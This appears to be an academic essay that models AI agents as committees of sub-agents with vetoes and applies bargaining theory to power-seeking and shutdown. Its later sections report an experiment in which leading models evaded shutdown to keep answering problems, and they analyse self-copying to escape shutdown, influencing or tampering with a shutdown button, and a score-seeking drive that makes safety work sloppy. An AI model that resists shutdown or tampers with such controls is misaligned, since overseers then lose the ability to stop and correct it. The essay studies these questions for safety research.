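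B needs at least two racks for each hectare cleared. At exactly two, B neither gains nor loses, and the proposal passes because the other members favor it. An agent that added up the three members' scores with equal weights would value a rack at 5 and a hectare at 2, so it would clear a hectare for anything more than 0.4 of a rack. It would accept the second proposal, which has a total score of 6. The unanimity rule still allows clearing forest, but requires five times as many racks per hectare as this agent would.

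A has a veto too, but never uses it when the station gains racks and the only costs are cleared forest and delay. C accepts at most half a week of delay for each rack, while A would accept three weeks, so A accepts any such proposal that C accepts. A's veto matters for other kinds of change. If the station gave up a rack to save a week, C would gain 1, B would lose 1 and A would lose 2.

The example also shows how variety in the members' values narrows the set of changes they would all accept. If we count a rack, a hectare and a week as equal steps, A alone would accept half of all possible directions of change. A and C, whose values are fairly similar, would both accept 37.5 percent. A and B, who have less in common, would both accept 32 percent, and all three would accept about 24 percent.

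Whoever proposed a plan can adjust it after a veto. Hu and colleagues use a method called projection, which replaces a direction that conflicts with any objective with the closest direction that conflicts with none. With the same units as before, the closest acceptable version of the second proposal adds 2.4 racks and clears 1.2 hectares. This raises B's score from −2 to 0, though the station still gets more computing power and the village still loses some of its forest.

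This assumes that every member benefits from the shared computing power. B values each rack at 1 because, we can suppose, the station spends part of its computing time tracking wildlife. If the division rule gave A all the racks, B would value each rack at 0 and would veto any clearing, no matter how many racks came with it.

The result also depends on the assumption of fixed values. Suppose B gains 1 from each of the first three new racks and nothing from any after that, because three are enough to process all the wildlife data. Six racks are then worth 3 to B, less than the 4 it would lose, so B vetoes the third proposal. B wouldn't give up more than a hectare and a half for any number of racks.

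With fixed values, the committee could approve the third proposal repeatedly. After five rounds it would have 30 more racks and the village would have lost ten hectares of forest, with no member worse off at any step. If B valued the remaining forest more as it shrank, B would require more in return for each further loss, and the clearing might stop.

### Do several goals protect other people?

Eckersley (2018) argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have utility functions. The argument rests on theorems in ethics about conflicting aims that can't be reduced to one another. As an alternative, Eckersley considered uncertain objectives, including partially ordered ones. These leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, as a committee's preferences do.

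Eckersley ended with two conjectures, offered without proof, about how such objectives affect the risk to others. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. Here, an objective is certain if it gives a definite ranking of outcomes, and open-ended if there is always more to gain. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain or plural objectives mostly will not try to do so.

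The research station example offers some support for the second conjecture. An agent with only A's goals would clear the forest to gain two racks, and so would an agent that adds up all three members' scores. The committee refuses to do so for two racks, but it agrees to the same harm to the villagers for six. Both conjectures are about powerful agents, which are also the agents most likely to be in a position to make large gains.

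In this example, the forest's protection depends on whether some member values what the plan would damage and how much that member would gain from the plan, not on the number of goals. If B left the committee, A and C would approve the second proposal, and so would a committee with a hundred more members like them. An agent with only B's goals would reject it, even though its objective is certain and open-ended.

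A larger committee is more likely to contain such a member and less likely to approve a gain unanimously. The second conjecture is therefore somewhat plausible for large, varied committees. It is much less plausible for committees whose members all came from the same source, since they might all overlook the same harm.

The example shows that a plural objective is not enough by itself to prevent harm to others. One example can't refute a conjecture about most cases, but it does show that the conjecture needs some account of which members a committee is likely to have and which opportunities it is likely to encounter.

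It also matters whether gaining power means taking it from someone else. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that any of them could change the order just by suggesting it. Each friend has complete power over the order, and the others' power doesn't reduce it. When people want different things and won't defer, one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't stop them. The station's first proposal takes nothing from the villagers, so a committee could approve any number of plans like it without confirming Eckersley's fears.

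### Aversion to seeking power

So far we have assumed that members care only about the results of a change. Tarsney raises the possibility that an agent might also dislike the act of seeking power, and so refuse to seek it even when doing so would maximize expected utility. If agents can have arbitrarily strong aversions of this kind, we can't be certain that an agent will pursue any particular means, however useful.

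Tarsney doubts that this undermines weaker claims about what agents are likely to do. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. The two possibilities roughly cancel out, so agents may still be more likely than not to choose the option that gives them more power.

Under a unanimity rule, a possible aversion to power matters more than an equally likely attraction to it. Suppose each possible member has a 5 percent chance of a strong aversion to gaining power and a 5 percent chance of an equally strong attraction to it. For a single agent, these chances balance. A committee of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one averse member, who can veto the gain even if all the others are attracted to power. If we don't know the members' attitudes, we should therefore expect a committee to be less likely than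 a single agent to seek power.

The strength and form of the aversion matter too. If A came to dislike each new rack by 1, it would still value a rack at 2 and accept all three proposals. If B disliked each rack by 2, it would value a rack at −1 and veto even free computing power. An aversion might instead be to the act itself, whatever the amount. If B lost a fixed 3 points whenever the station took land from the village, it would reject six racks for two hectares but accept eight, which would leave it 1 point ahead. Only an aversion that no gain could outweigh would rule out such deals at every size.

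Seeking power often also involves risk. Tarsney points out that an agent that wants more power will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get it. On a committee, the member who will tolerate the least risk sets the limit. Suppose a plan to bring in two racks might fail by starting a fire that destroys two hectares of forest. A and C lose nothing from the fire, so they would go ahead at almost any odds. B gains 2 if the plan succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, so it agrees only if the chance of failure is at most one in three. The agent that adds up the members' scores would accept a chance of up to 71 percent.

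Very large gains can overcome this caution. Tarsney argues that most expected-utility maximizers would find near-absolute power tempting, unless they were already doing very well or the attempt had serious downsides. We can predict less about whether an agent will seek power if nobody can get close to absolute power and seeking it rules out other things the agent wants, such as a quiet life.

### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

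*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The weakest is that, for a wide range of goals, certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of success. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that these agents are likely to pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

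Thorstad's own attitude to money shows why the stronger claims don't follow from the weakest. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. Thorstad admits to bending these scruples from time to time, but not enough to do something dramatically wrong.

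We could model Thorstad as a committee, with one member for each of these concerns. The member that cares about other people's welfare would veto a robbery that paid only for a holiday. It might not veto one that paid for a hospital, because money is useful to that member too. The usefulness of resources can therefore lead members to agree on harmful gains as well as harmless ones. The members that care about fairness and the law are harder to win over if they object to the robbery itself.

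Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals favor seeking power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A goal is an assignment of rewards to states, and shuffling the same rewards among the states produces new goals. Suppose the agent has two choices, and the possible futures after the first include a copy of every future the second offers. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, at least as many of the shuffled goals favor the first choice as favor the second. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so it offers very few options.

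Thorstad's first objection is that this result isn't about disempowering people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but gave little argument for it. An agent that wants to keep its options open might use them to help people or save whales.

The second objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, it offers more options than the outside world, so the theorem now implies that agents would tend to go in. If they really would, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they would instead stay out because Dreamland is hardly different from being shut down, then counting states was never a good guide to what they would do.

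Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards. Someone who puts a value of 1 on helping an old lady across the street and −100 on robbing her would become a robber if we swapped the two numbers. That doesn't mean this person could easily have turned out that way, because upbringing, or training for an AI system, makes some values far more likely than others.

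These objections are at least as serious for a committee, because every member must agree, not just most of them. In the research station example, such a theorem could at most show that members usually place a positive value on racks. What happens to the forest also depends on whether the committee includes a member like B, and on how many racks that member would want in exchange for a hectare. Those facts depend on how the agent came by its goals, which Turner and colleagues did not model.

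## How the gain is divided, and why a member may refuse it

The simple argument fails because a committee may refuse resources that every member could use. Each member would be better off if it controlled the new computing power itself, but the committee controls it, and what each member receives depends on the division rule. In the test for small changes, the division was already settled, but often the members must bargain over it, and a gain in resources can change the outcome.

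### A free processor

Suppose a robot has one member that cares only about chess and another that cares only about checkers. Each scores a day from 0, for no play, to 1, for the best day the robot can currently manage. The robot has four possible schedules.

| Schedule | Chess member | Checkers member |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Checkers only | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chess only | 1 | 0 |

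The members can also pick a schedule by lottery, and each judges a lottery by its expected score. If they fail to agree, the robot stands idle, so both get a default score of 0.

Economists call this a bargaining problem. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any one party can bring about the default by refusing to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed the rule that the parties choose the agreement with the highest product of their gains over the default. Here that is the mixed schedule, with a product of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

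Now someone offers the robot a free processor. It speeds up chess so much that the robot could fit in a full day's chess and most of a day's checkers, for scores of 1 and 0.7. All the old schedules remain possible. The new schedule's scores have a product of 0.7, the highest available, so under Nash's rule the members adopt it. The chess member's score rises from 0.75 to 1, while the checkers member's falls from 0.75 to 0.7. If the checkers member can foresee this, it vetoes the processor.

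With the processor, the members could have avoided this loss by using a lottery that kept chess at 0.75 and raised checkers to 0.775. But from that point they can raise the chess score by a third while lowering the checkers score by only a tenth. Because their rule maximizes a product, they make that exchange. The processor reduces how much of the checkers score they must give up for a given gain in chess, so they choose more chess.

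The numbers come from an example in Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), which uses it to argue for a different rule. *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), a set of reading notes on their article, gives the objection that the second player, here the checkers member, has good reason to demand more after the change, not less. Whatever score the chess member insists on, the checkers member's best possible score is at least as high as before, and usually higher. If the chess member insists on 0.9, for instance, that score rises from 0.3 to 0.73.

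### Whether the old agreement survives

The checkers member loses because the two decisions have different defaults. When the committee decides whether to install the processor, the default is to carry on with the mixed schedule, which gives each member 0.75. When the members later bargain over how to use the processor, the default is that the robot sits idle. Installing the processor reopens an agreement that had protected the checkers member.

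If the old agreement instead stays in force until the members replace it, they bargain from 0.75 each. Nash's rule then maximizes

(x − 0.75)(y − 0.75), where y = 1 − 0.3x.

Here x is the chess score and y is the best checkers score possible at that chess score. The maximum is at about x = 0.79 and y = 0.76. The robot could achieve this by following the new schedule on about 79 days in 100 and playing only checkers on the other 21. Both members gain, so neither has a reason to veto the processor.

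The committee in *Why Subagents?* works like this because it compares each change with what it already has. But this comparison protects a member only if the arrangement that member relies on can still hold after the gain. An agreement to share ten hours of computing time doesn't settle who gets the next ten, and new equipment may make the old schedule impossible to enforce. The chess member could also prevent the veto by making a binding promise to leave the checkers member with at least 0.75.

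A stronger fallback would also protect the checkers member. In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), the economist William Thomson showed that, under the best-known bargaining rules, a party's payoff rises when its default improves and the others' stay the same. Suppose the checkers member could count on 0.5 without any agreement, perhaps because it had a simple checkers program of its own. Before the processor arrived, the members would still choose the mixed schedule. Afterwards, Nash's rule would give about 0.83 to the chess member and 0.75 to the checkers member, which would then have no objection. Whether the committee accepts the processor can therefore depend on what a member could do alone, even if it never has to.

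### Why members with vetoes might follow Nash's rule

One reason to expect a committee to use Nash's rule is that it doesn't require the members to share a scale. If the chess member scored its days out of 100 instead of out of 1, every product would be 100 times larger, and the same schedule would still have the largest. Nash proved that his rule is the only one with this property that also meets three other conditions. It never picks an option when another available option is better for everyone, it treats members in identical positions identically, and it doesn't change its choice when some of the rejected options are removed.

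Models of the bargaining process give another reason. *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* (Vartiainen, 2012) describes a game in which several players divide a pie and each has a veto. One player proposes a division and the others accept or reject it in turn. If all accept, the game ends. Otherwise, the first to refuse makes the next proposal after a delay, and everyone prefers to get pie sooner. If each player always makes the same proposal and judges an offer only by the share it would get, the division they agree on approaches Nash's as the delay shrinks.

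With two players, the result holds even if they can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. With three or more, such responses can support any division, because the players can threaten to give nothing to whoever deviates. So we may not be able to predict how a committee of three or more members would divide a gain, and a member that can't predict its share may be wary of a gain it would otherwise welcome.

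The outcome also depends on patience. If two players care only about how much pie they get and they discount the future at rates r₁ and r₂, the first player's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂). A player with a third of the other's discount rate gets three quarters of the pie. With the same adjustment for patience, the checkers member would lose from the processor only if its discount rate were between a third and about 3.3 times the chess member's. A more patient checkers member would keep the same score, and a less patient one would gain, because its score without the processor would have been below 0.7. Two committees with the same goals and vetoes could therefore respond differently to the same offer if their members differed in patience.

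### Two rules that protect members from growth

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule uses each member's aspiration, which is the best score that member could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below the default. The rule moves every member the same fraction of the way from its default to its aspiration, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Before the processor, both members have an aspiration of 1 and get 0.75. Afterwards, their aspirations are still 1, and they each get about 0.77.

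This rule replaces Nash's condition about rejected options with a requirement that a member not end up worse off when the set of possible payoffs expands without raising anyone else's aspiration. The processor expands the set without changing either member's aspiration, yet Nash's rule leaves the checkers member worse off.

But Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule can hurt a member when growth raises another's aspiration. Suppose a faster robot has time for a full day of each game, so both members score 1. An upgrade would let it play two days' worth of chess in a day if it played no checkers, giving the chess member 2 and the checkers member 0, and the members could mix this with the old schedule. The chess member's aspiration rises to 2 while the checkers member's stays at 1, so the rule gives the chess member twice as much. The scores become about 1.33 and 0.67, and the checkers member loses a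 third of its play because the chess member's aspiration rose. Under Nash's rule, both would have stayed at 1.

A third rule, the egalitarian one, gives every member the same gain over its default and makes that gain as large as possible. The next table compares all three rules, with the chess member's score first.

| Change | Before, under all three rules | After, Nash | After, Kalai–Smorodinsky | After, egalitarian |
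|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free processor | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 0.70 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| Double-chess upgrade | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1, 1 |

The egalitarian rule is the only one that never makes a member worse off when the possibilities expand and the default stays the same. If everyone could gain at least 0.75 before, everyone still can, so the equal gain can't shrink. The members also reach the same result whether they bargain from the idle robot or from the old agreement. In the processor example, each ends up with 0.77 either way. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, traces both conditions, that growth hurts nobody and that members can negotiate step by step, to work by Ehud Kalai in 1977. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the result on growth to games where smaller groups can also make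 deals on their own. Given some other weak conditions, egalitarian rules are the only ones under which growth never hurts anyone.

The egalitarian rule is difficult to apply to a committee because equal gains require a common scale. If the chess member scored its days out of 2, the rule would give it only about 0.43 of its best day after the processor arrived, and the checkers member 0.87. Changing the units used to record a member's preferences shouldn't change what it can get by bargaining, so Vartiainen considers the rule hard to justify as a description of how people behave.

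A committee could still adopt such a rule deliberately, and the scale wouldn't have to be correct. Rachmilevitch studies a wider family of proportional rules, which fix the ratio of the members' gains in advance. Growth hurts nobody under any of these rules, as long as the ratio doesn't change when a new resource arrives. For example, if the chess member's scale is doubled, the processor still raises both members' scores, though only slightly. Fixing a ratio isn't the same as having a utility function, because the members use the ratio only to share gains, and no member has to accept a loss because another gains more.

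In *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, Chen and Maskin (1999) suggest a way to set the scale without judging who is better off. Each party gives a score of 1 to the best outcome it can conceive of under any possible technology. Unlike an aspiration, this standard doesn't move when technology improves, because it already allows for every future improvement.

Chen and Maskin also give a practical reason to care whether growth hurts anyone. In their model, two parties divide a stock of inputs, and each uses its share to produce something privately. If an improvement in one party's technology would leave the other worse off, the other has a motive to sabotage it. Setting aside some special cases, they proved that only the egalitarian rule removes this motive while wasting nothing and giving equal payoffs to parties with identical uses for the inputs. A committee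 member might therefore not only veto new equipment but also prefer another member's programs to run badly, if it had any control over how well they ran.

### Sharing the resource itself

All three rules depend only on the members' payoffs. A committee might instead divide the resource directly, for example by giving each member half of the computing time. Economists call a division rule resource monotonic if having more to divide never makes anyone worse off.

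With a single resource, this is easy to achieve. If two members split computing time in half, an extra hour gives each another 30 minutes. Chen and Maskin note that an equal split of one good also wastes nothing, provided that each further unit is worth no more to a member than the one before. Without that condition, an equal split can be a poor choice. If each member needs all ten hours to finish a calculation, five hours are worthless to both, and they would do better to toss a coin for all ten.

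Nash's rule is also resource monotonic with two members and one resource, at least when each extra hour adds no more than the one before. The rule divides the hours so that one more hour would raise either member's payoff by the same percentage, and that percentage falls as a member gets more hours. If the total grew but one member got fewer hours, an extra hour would raise that member's payoff by a larger percentage than before, and the other's by a smaller one. Moving time back to the first member would then raise the product of their payoffs, so the rule must give both members more hours when the total grows.

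But the agents in arguments about instrumental convergence typically gather several resources. Youngsub Chun and William Thomson studied this case in *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988). Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's are both resource monotonic for two people and one good, but neither is with two or more goods.

To see how a second resource makes the difference, suppose the robot's arm can work for eight hours a day. A chess win takes an hour of arm time and an hour of computing, while a checkers win takes only an hour of arm time. The robot starts with two hours of computing a day, and then someone offers to raise this to eight.

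| Rule | Wins with two hours of computing | Wins with eight hours of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2 chess, 6 checkers | 4 chess, 4 checkers |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.6 chess, 6.4 checkers | 4 chess, 4 checkers |
| Egalitarian | 2 chess, 2 checkers | 4 chess, 4 checkers |

Fractions are averages over several days, and the default is no wins. While computing was scarce, the chess member couldn't use most of the arm time, so it was left for the checkers member. With more computing, the chess member would compete for that time. Under Nash's rule, the checkers member would then win two fewer games a day, so it vetoes the offer.

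The egalitarian rule avoids this only by wasting arm time. With two hours of computing, the chess member can't win more than two games, so the checkers member gets two as well and the arm stands idle for four hours. A committee that follows the unanimity rule would use those hours for checkers, because that helps one member without hurting the other. The checkers member would then have six wins, and would lose two of them if the committee later moved to four of each.

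### What Moulin and Thomson proved

Hervé Moulin and William Thomson proved in *Can everyone benefit from growth* (1988) that no division rule can avoid this problem in every case while also always meeting two other requirements.

- **Efficiency.** No other division would be a Pareto improvement.
- **Resource monotonicity.** When there is more to divide, everyone benefits.
- **An equal-division guarantee.** Everyone does at least as well as they would with an equal share of every resource.

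The robot's arm illustrates the conflict. With two hours of computing, the chess member can use only two hours of arm time, so any efficient division gives the checkers member at least six wins. With eight hours of computing, an equal share of both resources would be enough for four wins each. The guarantee therefore requires at least four wins for each member, and the eight hours of arm time allow only eight wins in total. The checkers member drops from at least six wins to four, whatever formula the committee uses.

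The result holds even if the checkers member can use computing. Suppose it could turn each hour of computing it controlled into a fifth of a win by analysing its past games. It would then want more computing for itself, as the simple argument assumes. But the guarantee and efficiency would together leave it with 4.8 wins after the increase, down from at least six before. If it expected a division like this, it would refuse a resource that it would have accepted for its own use.

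Moulin and Thomson's second result replaces the equal-division guarantee with the seemingly weaker condition that no member gets more of every resource than another. This condition is also incompatible with efficiency and resource monotonicity together, so any efficient rule under which growth always benefits everyone must sometimes give one member more of every resource than another.

A committee of drives can still agree to gain resources despite these theorems, because it need not be fair and can drop the equal-division guarantee. If it treats its current division as the default, no member can lose. But the extra computing then helps no member, because the chess member can win a third game only by taking an hour of arm time from the checkers member. The increase therefore isn't a Pareto improvement, and the committee has no reason to make it. It would accept the computing if it came with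 another hour of arm time, because the chess member could then win three games while the checkers member still won six. So a committee may want several resources together without wanting one of them alone.

How often this happens depends on how the members use their resources. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) studies the case where the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. One well-known rule gives every member an equal budget of imaginary money and finds prices at which together they would buy everything exactly once. One of the arguments the paper gives for this rule is that more goods never hurt anyone. With additive values, the rule produces the same payoffs as Nash's rule starting from nothing. The trouble with the robot's arm arises because chess needs computing and arm time together, so values aren't additive. Most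 real projects are partly like this, since computers need electricity and robots need both computers and electricity.

### Information that both members refuse

These problems can also arise with information, even though one member can have it without leaving less for another. A single agent that maximizes expected utility can't expect to lose from free information, since it can ignore what it learns. But a committee may be unable to ignore what its members know, because they will use it when they bargain.

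Suppose one member owns the output of a solar panel and the other owns the output of a wind turbine. Tomorrow will be either sunny and still or cloudy and windy, with equal probability. The panel will produce 100 units of energy if it is sunny and none if it is cloudy, and the turbine will do the reverse. Each member's utility is the square root of the energy it gets, so its first 50 units add more utility than its next 50.

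If the members don't know tomorrow's weather, they can insure each other by agreeing to share whatever is produced. Each then gets 50 units for certain, with a utility of √50, or about 7.07. If they hear a perfect forecast before they agree, the member that learns it will have 100 units has no reason to share. It gets a utility of √100 = 10, and the other gets 0. Each member has an even chance of either result, so its expected utility from hearing the forecast is 5. Both therefore refuse to hear it, even for free. Each would give up as much as half of its guaranteed 50 units to prevent the announcement, because 25 units for certain also have a utility of 5.

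The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect, now called the Hirshleifer effect, in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He argued that a community of risk-averse people would pay someone who knew the future not to reveal it before they had traded. News about which goods will be valuable makes some people rich and others poor, and once it is out they can't insure against it.

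*Relational Communication* (2019), a paper on long-term relationships in which one party advises another, connects Hirshleifer's argument to the more general point that extra information can add to the conditions an agreement must satisfy. Before the forecast, sharing only has to be better for each member on average, but afterwards it has to be better for each member in the weather that is coming. Whatever the forecast, sharing is not better for one of them.

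Yet either member would like to see the forecast alone. Suppose the solar member looks at it secretly, and the unsuspecting wind member is willing to share. The solar member then agrees to share only if the day will be cloudy, which raises its expected utility from 7.07 to about 8.54 and lowers the wind member's to about 3.54. Hirshleifer found the same contrast in a model of a community whose members have identical stocks of corn and identical harvest prospects. One person who secretly learns how the harvest will turn out can raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 by trading on the news, or to 10.88 by speculating before it becomes public. If everyone learns it at once, they all stay at 9.54, because nobody can find a trading partner who knows less. As with computing power, a member's wish to have the information for itself doesn't mean the committee will agree to acquire it.

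Hirshleifer gave two exceptions. The first is when people have already made their trades, so news no longer puts them at risk. In the energy example, once the members have a binding agreement to share, a forecast leaves each with 50 units and neither objects. The second is information that helps people produce more. With the agreement in place, a forecast that raised total output from 100 to 110 units would give each member 55, and both would want it. Without the agreement, one member would get the whole output, and the forecast would have to double it to 200 units before the members were willing to hear it. A committee that agrees on shares first can therefore accept useful information it would otherwise refuse.

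Disagreement about the future can instead make a group too eager for information. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Each owner is convinced that their own horse will win and expects to make $90 by betting on it, so none would pay for the race alone, but several would gladly share the cost. Similarly, committee members with conflicting beliefs might vote unanimously for an expensive experiment because each expects the result to favor its side.

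## Survival, shutdown and changes to the membership

A member needs the agent only while the agent can do something for it, and some members may do better if the agent stops. This complicates the simple argument that every member wants the agent to keep running because each acts through it. The earlier discussion of bargains over processors and forecasts also assumed that the agent would keep running.

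Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar point about agents with several goals. Survival may help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so we can't predict whether an agent will protect itself without knowing its goals and how it balances them. A committee under the unanimity rule balances them through vetoes and a default, so we need to know what each member would gain from survival and what happens if they disagree.

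### Who gains from survival

Imagine a library robot whose committee has four members. The chess member wants to win as many games as possible, so it gains from every extra day the robot runs. The catalogue member wanted the library's card catalogue copied into a database, and the robot finished that job last month. The garden member wants rain for the library's garden, but the robot can't affect the weather. The quiet member wants a silent reading room and would prefer the robot to stop, because the robot's motors are noisy.

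Whether the catalogue member wants the robot to keep running depends on what could undo the work. If nothing can, the member no longer needs the robot and is as indifferent as the garden member. If the database needs regular backups, the catalogue member still needs the robot, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker might keep checking its 32 paperclips. If the robot's chess programs might overwrite the database, the catalogue member would rather the robot stopped.

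*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses deliberately satisfying some of an AI's aims. Its main example is an AI that largely wants to help but also has a drive to score well, which makes its safety work sloppy. Satisfying that drive might free the AI to concentrate on helping. If we treat the drive as a member of the committee, the way developers satisfy it affects its attitude to shutdown. A single reward that nobody could take back would leave it with nothing more to gain from survival, whereas a daily reward that ended at shutdown would give it a reason to keep the AI running.

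### What happens when members disagree

The chess member prefers the robot to keep running, and the quiet member prefers it to stop. They disagree, so the outcome depends on the default, as with the flatmates' lease.

| Default | What the committee would have to approve | Who can block it | Result if members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps running | Shutting itself down | Any member that wants to continue | It keeps running |
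| Someone else switches the robot off | Resisting | Any member that would rather accept shutdown | It stops |

The same committee can therefore seem determined to survive in one situation and indifferent to survival in another. Suppose a committee has ten members, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of wanting to continue and otherwise prefers shutdown. If the default is to keep running, the agent shuts itself down only if all ten members prefer that, and the chance of this is one in ten billion. If someone is about to switch it off, it resists only if all ten want to continue, and the chance of this is about 35 percent.

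Even a member that needs the agent may block resistance to shutdown. Suppose the chess member cared only about tonight's tournament, and the library planned to switch the robot off tomorrow. The robot could escape by copying itself to another computer, but the chess member would veto this because the copying would use up computing time that the robot needs for the tournament.

A decision about something else can also change the default. A backup battery would let the robot finish its games during power cuts, and might add no noise. But once the robot has a battery, the library can't stop it by cutting the power, so the robot keeps running unless it decides to stop. To keep its influence over shutdown, the quiet member has to foresee this and veto the battery.

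### When the default is in dispute

It isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading AI models a list of math problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

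Suppose an AI in this position had a task member, which wants to answer every problem, and an obedient member, which wants to shut down when told to. If the default is the usual routine, the AI asks for the next problem and shuts down, and the obedient member can veto any attempt to avoid the shutdown. If the default is to finish the list, the task member can veto the shutdown. If the default is to do nothing, the AI stays on but gets no more problems. The task member then loses nothing if the AI shuts down, and the obedient member wants it to, so the committee approves the shutdown.

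The members disagree about which of these defaults is best, so they can't use the unanimity rule to choose one. Someone has to settle the default before the rule can work.

A team at Google DeepMind later told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for problems. Thorstad reports that this eliminated the resistance, as did telling the models that a more capable system was going to replace them. A committee might respond this way if the explanation made shutdown part of its usual routine. But so might a model with one goal that had misunderstood what its users wanted, so the results aren't evidence that these models contain committees.

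### An AI made of two members with vetoes

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) suggested building an AI from two members so that it would accept shutdown. They wanted the AI to respond to a shutdown button, not try to influence whether anyone presses it, and build only AIs that do the same. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, had struggled to achieve all three at once.

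In the simplest version, the AI acts, someone then presses the button or leaves it alone, and the AI acts again. A task member has a utility function u₁ for ordinary work, and a shutdown member has a utility function u₂ for shutting down. Either can veto an action, in which case the AI takes a default action. The two members maximize different expected values:

- Task member: E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations]
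- Shutdown member: E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations]

The do() notation means the member plans as if something outside the world will set the button to that state, whatever anyone in the world does. So the task member acts as if nobody will press the button, and the shutdown member acts as if somebody certainly will.

These assumptions make it easy for the members to reach a deal. The task member agrees to give up control if someone presses the button, and the shutdown member agrees to give it up if nobody does, because each thinks it loses nothing by agreeing.

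Before the AI knows whether the button will be pressed, the vetoes keep it able both to do its task and to shut down. Suppose the AI could build a helper. Compared with the default, a helper that ignored the button would be worth 10 to the task member and −5 to the shutdown member, while one that obeyed it would be worth 9 and 1. The shutdown member would veto the disobedient helper, and both would accept the obedient one. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that the AI won't try to influence the button, since neither member thinks it can, but they are least confident about this claim.

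Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the default action is a problem. Doing nothing is the obvious safe default, but a shutdown member that was happy with it would veto everything else. A commenter on the post suggests adding an action that also does nothing but gives the shutdown member a bonus. The task member could then withhold its consent to the bonus until the shutdown member let it do some work. Wentworth and Lorell would also like the task member to have most of the bargaining power. Another commenter objects that a member with a real veto can demand an equal share by threatening to block everything.

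The shutdown member might also veto useful investments. Suppose an investment takes 1 unit now and returns 10 units in every later period. The shutdown member expects the AI to stop before any return arrives, so if it values the same things as the task member, it counts only the loss. It needn't object if its utility function ignores that loss.

A more basic problem is that both members act on false beliefs, which an outsider could exploit. Suppose the button works perfectly and there is a 30 percent chance that the human operator will decide to press it. Someone offers the AI a ticket that pays $10 if the button's state doesn't match the operator's decision. The task member is certain that the button will stay unpressed, so it thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a mismatch and values the ticket at $3. The shutdown member is certain that the button will end up pressed, so it thinks the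 chance is 70 percent and values the ticket at $7. If both have a use for money, they will agree to buy the ticket for $2, even though it never pays out.

The vetoes don't protect the button either. The shutdown member assumes the button will be pressed even if someone removes it, so it has no reason to veto the removal. Wentworth and Lorell concede that their AI wouldn't actively maintain the button or protect the people who use it.

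A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, tried a version without the false beliefs, in which the members use Nash's rule to divide what they gain. The AI then maximizes the expected product of their utilities. A.H. set the shutdown member's utility to zero whenever the AI ignores a pressed button, which makes the product zero, so the AI always obeys. But it still has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the product will be 0.4 if someone presses the button and 0.8 if nobody does, and the two are equally likely. The expected product is 0.6. If the AI can cut the chance of a press to 10 percent by doing something that lowers the product by 0.05 whether or not anyone presses the button, it will, because the expected product rises to 0.71.

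Wentworth replied that A.H. had left out the do() operations, which remove the incentive to interfere. If so, the vetoes alone can't keep the AI from tampering with the button. The beliefs that prevent tampering also let an outsider sell the AI worthless tickets.

### Gaps between lives of different lengths

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training an AI to have preferences only between trajectories, or possible lives, of the same length. This approach doesn't need a committee. An AI whose job was to earn money would prefer earning $2 before a noon shutdown to earning $1 before a noon shutdown. But it would have no preference between either of these and a life that ended at midnight, however much it earned by then.

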